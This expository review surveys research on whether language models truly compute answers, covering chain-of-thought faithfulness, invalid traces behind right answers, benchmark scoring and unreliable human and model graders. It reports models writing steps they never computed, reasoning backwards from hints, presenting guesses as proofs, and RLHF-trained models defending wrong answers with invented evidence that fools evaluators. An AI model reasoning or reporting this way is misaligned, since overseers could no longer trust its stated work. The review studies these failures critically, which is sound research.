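Interventions can also be unnaturally strong. Feucht and colleagues could make Llama give a chosen answer by moving its internal state around the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the answer. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

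A readable structure may also have little to do with the calculation. Llama represents the months themselves as a circle, which probes can find easily, but the patching experiments showed that it answers date questions by converting the month to a number and adding, rather than by moving around the circle.

Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the column sum inside Qwen3-4B and another to read the carry, then combined the two with ordinary code. This corrected 30% of the digits the model was about to get wrong and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. The result shows that the network contained the information needed for the right answer, but the researchers' code did the final addition.

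In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer circles alone would improve Llama's answers. They asked the same kind of month question with larger offsets, which produced internal sums of up to 96. Llama got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% overall. Fine-tuning on sums of up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles clearer. When they copied only the clearer circles into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3%, and copying random directions had no more effect.

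Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models recovered most of the improvement, so the fine-tuning had also changed something the probes for the circles did not detect. The fine-tuned model improved most on sums up to 36, only one 12-month cycle beyond its training range.

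## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

Interpreting a network's computation takes hours for even a short prompt, so people who want to know how a model reached an answer usually read its trace. About a quarter of the papers surveyed in *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) explicitly treated traces as a way to interpret models. This assumes that the traces are faithful, meaning that the model relied on the steps it wrote. People also tend to take a right answer as a sign that the trace is valid. Validity is easier to test than faithfulness, because a program that encodes the problem's structure can check every step.

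### A word problem that a program can check

iGSM is a program that generates artificial school maths problems. Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Yuanzhi Li and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced it in a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, where they used it to argue that small transformers learn to reason. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used the same generator to test whether models that give the right answer also write a valid trace.

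One of their problems asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. Slightly reworded, it gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The solution has five steps:

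| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem also doesn't include the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to work out that this is the sum of the ilea and the salivary glands.

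For each problem, the generator stores a dependency graph that links every quantity to the ones needed to calculate it. Organs per manatee, for example, depends on ilea per manatee and salivary glands per manatee. The program then makes four checks:

- Each step uses only quantities that earlier steps defined.
- Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph requires.
- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
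- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

A trace that passes all four is valid. The program checks the final answer separately.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on about 51 million of these problems. None needed more than 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five), and each included a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

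| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no error visible without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 251 of 397 |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 328 of 595 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

The last column counts traces whose errors show up only when someone compares them with the problem. At 23 operations, about one in six correct answers came with such a trace. None of the invalid traces in the table contained an arithmetic error, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed them. Most of the other invalid traces at 23 operations broke the required format, for example by using a capital U when the trace had defined only a lowercase u.

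A right answer was still some evidence of a valid trace. At 23 operations, 68% of right answers had one, compared with 6% of wrong answers.

The individual steps became less reliable outside the training range, as they did in Sun's program traces. About 99% of all traces were valid at 15 operations, but only 42% were at 23. The extra steps explain little of this decline, since about 98% would have been valid at 23 operations if the error rate per operation had stayed the same.

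### How a wrong step can lead to the right answer

Suppose a model solving the manatee problem calculates organs per manatee by adding the number of ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh, instead of to the number of salivary glands. This step makes no sense, but the manatee and salivary gland counts are both 21, so the model still gets the correct results of 16 organs per manatee and 14 per marsh.

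At 23 operations, 377 right answers had traces whose only fault was a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong input happened to equal the right one or give the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In one trace, for example, it used the number of cells in the wrong organ, then multiplied that number by a quantity equal to zero. In most of the remaining cases, the wrong value affected later steps but not the final answer.

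These coincidences are unusually common in iGSM, because there are only 23 possible values and a single zero can make many later products zero. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With ordinary numbers, more of the wrong steps would have led to wrong answers, so the 31.6% figure doesn't apply to maths problems in general.

The checker also misses some errors because it tests which inputs a step uses but not how the step combines them. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The checker accepted it, although the answer was wrong. The true share of invalid traces may therefore be slightly higher.

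### Training on the wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on altered traces but kept the problems and final answers the same. The table shows how often each network gave the right answer.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
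| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The network trained on swapped traces learned to write steps that had nothing to do with the question. For a question about a shark's bones, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range without writing a single valid trace.

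The network trained without traces did better, at 88%, so this result isn't evidence that the irrelevant steps helped. Both networks did well mainly because many of the problems were short enough to solve without written steps. Nearly half needed four operations or fewer, and the swapped-trace network got almost all of these right. Its accuracy fell to 30% at 11 operations, and beyond the training range it did little better than always answering 0.

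In a more revealing test, the researchers put the tokens of the first few sentences of each trace in random order and left the rest intact. The networks learned to write a jumbled block followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces was valid. Yet the network trained on traces with 30% of their sentences scrambled solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace.

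In one of these traces, the numbers 13 and 22 in the normal sentences came from the jumbled block, and both were the correct values of quantities the model needed. In another, the model took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and got the wrong answer as a result. The block seems to have stored intermediate results in a form that people can't follow. A more direct test would have been to change a number in the block and see whether the answer changed.

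Correct traces helped most on long problems. At 20 operations, they raised accuracy from 18% to 83%, as one would expect if a single pass through the network can handle only a limited number of dependent steps. The written steps therefore helped the model, even though some did not form a valid derivation.

### Did the models learn to plan?

*Physics of Language Models*, which introduced iGSM, draws a more positive conclusion from models trained in almost the same way. One of its arguments is that the models could solve problems longer than any in training. It reports 99% accuracy at 15 operations and 77% at 23, counting a solution as correct only if its steps are right too. By the same standard, Puduppully and colleagues got only 40% at 23 operations, or 41% with twice as much training.

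Even the lower figure is evidence that the models did more than memorise solution templates. There are at least seven billion templates for 15-operation problems, and the original tests used only templates absent from the training data. But in both studies accuracy fell quickly as problems got longer, so neither shows that the models learned a procedure that works at every length.

The creators also found that the models almost always wrote the shortest possible solution, leaving out irrelevant facts such as the number of walruses. They took this as a sign that the models plan before they write. Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training trace was also as short as possible. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on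 the shortest traces. This shows that the models learned whether to include extra steps from their training data. But a model that leaves out irrelevant facts must still determine somehow that the answer doesn't depend on them.

In training, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain, so a model could write short solutions by working towards that quantity without considering the question. For a better test, the researchers kept the facts the same and asked about a different quantity. If the manatee question is about salivary glands per manatee, for example, the two steps about organs are no longer necessary.

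After this change, the share of correctly answered 20-operation problems with unnecessary steps in their traces rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities came from the chain for the original question, so the model was partly repeating a pattern from training. Still, more than 90% of the correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps, which would be surprising if the model always worked towards the end of the chain. A weaker version of the planning claim therefore still holds.

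The strongest evidence for planning comes from probes of the network's internal state, which showed which quantities a solution would need before the model had written any of it. The probes were 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% accurate on problems with 23. The model also seems to have used this information, because when it included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually marked that quantity as necessary.

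Puduppully and colleagues looked only at the written traces, so their results don't contradict this. They also did not measure faithfulness.

### Search logs for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had already found right answers after invalid traces in a different task. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a step-by-step trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the correct path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and its distance from the goal, ignoring walls. A program can replay the trace and check every entry.

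One model was trained on A* logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes with A* logs in this range, it found a correct path 68% of the time, and 88% of those paths came with a valid log. On mazes with A* logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path only 16% of the time, and 52% of those paths came with a valid log.

Swapping logs between mazes had a very different effect from swapping traces in iGSM. On one type of maze, a model trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes, one trained with correct logs solved 80%, and one trained with swapped logs solved 83%. Of the models trained on a second type of maze, the one trained with swapped logs solved 95% of unfamiliar cave-like mazes, and the one trained with correct logs solved 62%.

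Puduppully and colleagues suggest that trace content matters more in iGSM because longer problems need more sequential steps, whereas the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size. This doesn't explain why irrelevant logs helped so much. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation, as the added numbers did for Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier lookup tests. A consistent format also seems to matter, because accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a small share of the logs and recovered when they swapped all of them.

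Valmeekam and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, a common way to train reasoning models. It raised one model's success rate from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. In another model, nearly all the logs for familiar mazes were valid both before and after this training. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make logs less valid, but it doesn't always.

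### Steps with no sign of a calculation

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers have to compare it with something other than the problem, such as the model's internal features. Anthropic did this with traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out that step. The researchers found features that represented the square root of 64, so in this case the written step matched part of the computation.

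Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate. It sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

The model wrote these steps before giving its answer, whereas it described carrying the 1 only after answering. Finding no cosine calculation is weak evidence by itself, because the method could have missed one. The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence, because the researchers could see how the hint shaped the steps.

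### The same answer to opposite questions

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, so they have to look for inconsistencies in the outputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers. For one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

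Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but it also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. In the example the researchers give, it justified the first "no" by saying that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and the second by saying that comparing places on different continents makes little sense. Each explanation may sound reasonable alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

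The researchers tested 15 commercial and open models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points on questions of that type.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this bias.

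| Model | Pairs flagged as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often start with a bias towards one answer and then write reasons for it. Another explanation is that different wordings lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. This can't explain every case, because in the median model, 18% of the flagged pairs involved different arguments without such a change in the facts. Probes could also partly detect the bias before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers accept that this does not prove whether the answer or the reasons came first.

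The lowest rates are hard to interpret. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so unclear questions could account for the few pairs flagged in the best models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well partly because it often declined to commit to an answer. With up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, it did so at least once on 27% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

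### Proofs with a missing argument

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for gaps in correct solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup>

has a solution in positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that *n* = 1 works. It then tried a single example with *n* = 2, which failed, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any larger *n*. The final answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

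The researchers compared three pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model from the same developer. In all three pairs, a smaller share of the reasoning model's correct solutions contained a shortcut of this kind. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems, so they were not just random slips. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

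A gap like this makes a proof invalid, but the trace may still be faithful, since the model may have guessed at the point where the argument is missing. Arcuschin and colleagues call these traces unfaithful because the models present the guess as a proof. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also classed their own steps as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. They could therefore recognise the error, but may not have done so while writing the proof.

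### Measuring faithfulness across a whole trace

Contradictory answers and missing arguments reveal only some kinds of unfaithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that covers every step. They first work out which earlier steps are logically needed for each later one, much like the dependency graph in iGSM. They then measure how much the probabilities the model gives to each step depend on the steps before it. The unfaithfulness score is

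*D*<sub>1</sub> / (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub>),

where *D*<sub>2</sub> is the dependence on steps that logically support the current one, and *D*<sub>1</sub> is any further dependence on other steps.

In the manatee problem, the step for organs per manatee needs only the ilea and the salivary glands. If the number of manatees in the marsh also affected what the model wrote in that step, *D*<sub>1</sub> would increase. *D*<sub>1</sub> may therefore include harmless influences, such as a model repeating the wording of an unrelated step.

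On maths problems and questions that combined several facts, this score was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so selecting traces with right answers would be a poor way to find faithful ones. However, models were consistently less certain of their answers when those answers depended more on steps that did not logically support them.

Automatic detectors of unfaithful traces can give inconsistent verdicts. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of detector on about 15,000 traces from eight model families, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to see whether verdicts stayed the same after changes that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing the trace. Verdicts often changed, but more than 80% of this instability came from random seeds rather than the changes to the traces. Combining verdicts from four seeds made an ordinary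 detector almost as stable as one designed for stability.

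## Why do readers and automatic graders miss the failures?

Even an answer with no trace to check can hide its error. Consider this sum:

527,381,640,295 + 314,206,153,482 = 841,587,893,777.

The answer should be 841,587,793,777. The wrong answer includes a carry from a column that adds up to only 9, the close-carry error described earlier. This changes one digit in twelve and makes the total too large by about one part in eight million. The wrong answer still has the right number of digits, its first three digits match a rough estimate (527 + 314 = 841), and its last digit is right because 5 + 2 = 7, so most people would have to redo the sum to notice the error.

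### Form is easier to learn than content

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that each digit is one token. The loss on a 12-digit answer then depends on what the model has learned:

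| What the model has learned | Loss on the answer | Chance of a correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 138.2 | 10<sup>−60</sup> |
| The next 12 tokens are digits | 27.6 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Every digit except one, which it has narrowed down to two options | 0.7 | 50% |
| The whole sum | 0 | 100% |

Learning to write digits removes 80% of the loss. The last uncertain carry accounts for only 0.5%, although it decides whether the answer is right. The model also learns what numbers look like from every number in the training text, but it needs a procedure for addition to get the digits right on unfamiliar sums. So when a model's shortcut fails on a longer sum, it will usually still write a plausible answer.

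The experiments described earlier mostly fit this account. Most of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, and many invalid iGSM traces looked correct to anyone who had not seen the problem. But other invalid traces broke the required format.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by comparing generating text with classifying it. Any language model can classify text by accepting strings to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. The paper proves that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when separating valid outputs from plausible errors this way. The result applies when there are many plausible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

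Models rarely misspell words because misspellings are easy to recognise, but counting letters is harder for them. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. Every answer was a small number, as a correct answer would be, but the word contains only one D. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word before answering, got it right.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

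Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than answering "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 60 of the answers. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10% of them right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

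Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model's score falls from 64 to −44, while the other model still scores 60.

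Ordinary scoring also rewards a model for answering long sums with an unreliable method. By the earlier calculation, a model that gets 10% of close carries wrong would still get about 28% of 60-digit sums right. It would lose those points if it answered "I don't know" instead.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two proposed causes of confident errors besides scoring. The first is that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could avoid false statements by answering only what a calculator or a fixed database covers and declining everything else. The second is training on human approval, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

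The scoring argument is also incomplete, because accuracy scores penalise a model for leaving out an answer but not for labelling one as a guess. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers on the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, a test of research-level questions, and presented all of them as guesses. The grader looked only at the final answers, so the labels did not affect the score.

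The same researchers run BrokenArXiv, which gives models false statements to prove. A response earns three points for identifying the statement as false, two for stating that it has not been proved, one for proving a different statement without acknowledging the change, and none for claiming a proof. In August, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it.

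In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, both below the 66.7% that a model would get by never attempting a proof. Gemini scored 83.0% on ArXivMath that month, slightly ahead of Opus, so a model can be good at finding answers and still often claim proofs that it does not have.

### Training on human approval

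Developers also train models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training steers the main model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people miss a certain kind of error, this training does little to discourage it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models. Earlier models often avoided questions, while larger ones with more training to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors. The study found no level of difficulty at which the newer models were fully reliable. GPT-6 Astra's results on false statements show that a more capable model need not follow this pattern.

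In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could test it. The researchers used two different reward models in the question-answering task.

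| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more outputs after training, but hardly more of them were correct. When answering questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The reward for programs had depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem.

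In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original study's setup made it almost impossible to reward correct answers to the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, and the model in training received only the beginning, which left out necessary information in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

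They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, the other reward model or the programming task, but they found that the original setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

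The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though they are better evidence of what happens when training rewards persuasive answers that the grader can't check. The original team told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of factual knowledge, medical knowledge, and resistance to common falsehoods and disinformation.

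Readers' expectations also make failures easier to miss. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out that people see models write poems and answer intricate questions, so they assume the models won't get simple arithmetic wrong. The study found recognisable types of question that a model often failed on. Teaching people about these types helped by one measure, but it did not improve the accuracy of people and models working together.

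### Checking only the final answer

Automatic graders avoid some of these human weaknesses but have others. The simplest compare the final answer with a stored correct one, so they accept a right answer even if the derivation is invalid, as in the iGSM and Putnam problems described earlier. They can also reject a right answer in an unexpected form, a problem that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*.

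Language models have largely solved the second problem. Dekoninck and colleagues replaced their symbolic checker with a model that decides whether two answers are equivalent, and its verdicts were correct for 99.65% of responses. But comparing answers doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, which requires a grader to read the whole solution.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, did this for 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added others later. Each model attempted the six problems four times, and two experts graded every proof out of seven points. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven averaged 2 points or less. Some of these models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that ask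 only for a final number.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, though in two attempts OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. The most common errors were gaps in logic, such as calling an essential step trivial. Models also generalized patterns from small cases without proof.

### Language models as graders

Petrov and colleagues then gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade the same proofs. The table shows the average total out of 42 for some of the models.

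| Author of the proofs | Experts | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It gave its highest score to QwQ, one of the weakest models, perhaps because QwQ's solutions were simpler and easier to follow. o4-mini was closer to the experts but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

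Newer models score much higher on such problems. *MathArena* (2025) reported that models still scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA. The problems were new and a jury of three language models graded the proofs, so this isn't quite the same test. When Dekoninck and colleagues checked the jury's grades by hand, they found them too generous. Still, the rise from 30% (12.6 out of 42 points) is far too large for generous grading alone to be a likely explanation.

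Model graders have improved less than the models that write proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 flawed proofs that kept most of the form of a good one. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. Models given a correct solution and a marking scheme all stayed below 0.70 under standard grading methods, and the best model without them reached only 0.53.

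Even with that help and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many out of seven, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, gave 0.6 too few.

Grading improved when the model had to write an argument for every possible grade and then choose the fairest argument. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its excess fell to 0.3 points. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, so it would not work on a new theorem. The study also covers only six problems, and several of its models now have stronger successors.

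### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Readers can overlook a failure on a problem that looks too easy to get wrong, and benchmark scores can fail to reveal it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models the Alice in Wonderland problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. If Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, how many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is their sister too.

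Researchers wrote four versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers, all 7 or lower, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, a difference that its 48% average does not show. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most of the other ordinary models stayed below 40%.

The models could do the separate parts of the task. When the question was how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, the large swings mostly disappeared. On the versions that models usually got wrong, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. Wrong answers often came with a persuasive explanation and a confident tone.

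Familiarity with the problem could hide the weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the original question was published, answered it almost perfectly but did badly on a similar, still unpublished question about Alice and Bob. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after the researchers trained it on the original question. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that Claude did well on the original question because it had seen it in training.

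Reasoning models did better, though the accuracy of many still varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, but 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, and they averaged above 70% on the later versions.

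The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show whether models of late 2026 still have this weakness. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini suggest the weakness was already shrinking, unless those models had seen similar problems in training. The study also used only four to six versions of each problem, too few to show what makes some numbers harder than others.

### Misleading answers without intent to deceive

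None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. A model can write a wrong sum with a confident explanation just because training taught it the form of both and its graders rewarded answers they could not properly check. Deliberate deception would require the model to represent its answer as false and give it in order to make someone believe it.

Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour in their RLHF study unintended, meaning that the developers did not set out to produce it. They tested a probe that detects flawed programs almost perfectly when the programs come from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On their own model's errors, the probe did little better than chance. The two kinds of error may therefore look different inside a network, but a failed probe can't show what a model intended.

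Finding the right answer inside a network would not prove deception either. As described earlier, Qwen3-4B sometimes held the information for the right digit just before writing a wrong one, but noise in the carry can explain those errors.

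## Which tests tell a working procedure from an imitation?

Testers have to do more than count right answers to familiar questions, because a model can reach a right answer through a shortcut or give a wrong one even when its network contained the information for the right one. Which tests they can use depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it questions can use the first three tests in the table. Checking and editing steps requires the model's trace, and changing activations requires its weights.

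| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problems, scored exactly | The model has no shortcut that usually fails at that size | The model is unreliable at that size | Output limits or occasional slips can look like a missing method |
| Changes with a known effect on the answer | The answer responds correctly to those changes | The model relies on something irrelevant or misses something relevant | A model that always gives the same answer passes whenever the answer should stay the same |
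| Pattern of errors | Scattered errors suggest slips | Errors on one kind of input suggest a missing rule | Different faults can produce the same pattern |
| A program that checks every step | The trace is a valid derivation | At least one step is wrong or badly formatted | The model may not have used the steps |
| Editing a written step | The answer depends on that step | The answer came from somewhere else | A model that corrects the edit seems to have ignored it |
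| Changing internal activations | The answer depends on that part of the network's state | The change missed whatever the network uses | A strong edit can create a state that never occurs naturally |

### Larger problems with exact answers

Exact scoring takes little compute for most algorithmic tasks, because an ordinary program can work out the answers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a simple program that reads a list of swaps and applies them. It solved all 15 test documents and processed 1,000 events in about a quarter of a millisecond.

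A score also needs a baseline. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for state tracking in long texts, reports the scores of simple strategies such as random guessing, because weaker models may do worse than these. Even a high score can fall below a simple baseline. *Persistence Floors* (2026) describes a navigation model that predicted its own next internal representation and explained 97.94% of the variation. Copying the previous representation explained 99.62%, because consecutive observations were nearly identical. Of 14 recent papers that reported this kind of prediction score, 11 gave nothing to compare it with.

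### Changes with a known effect

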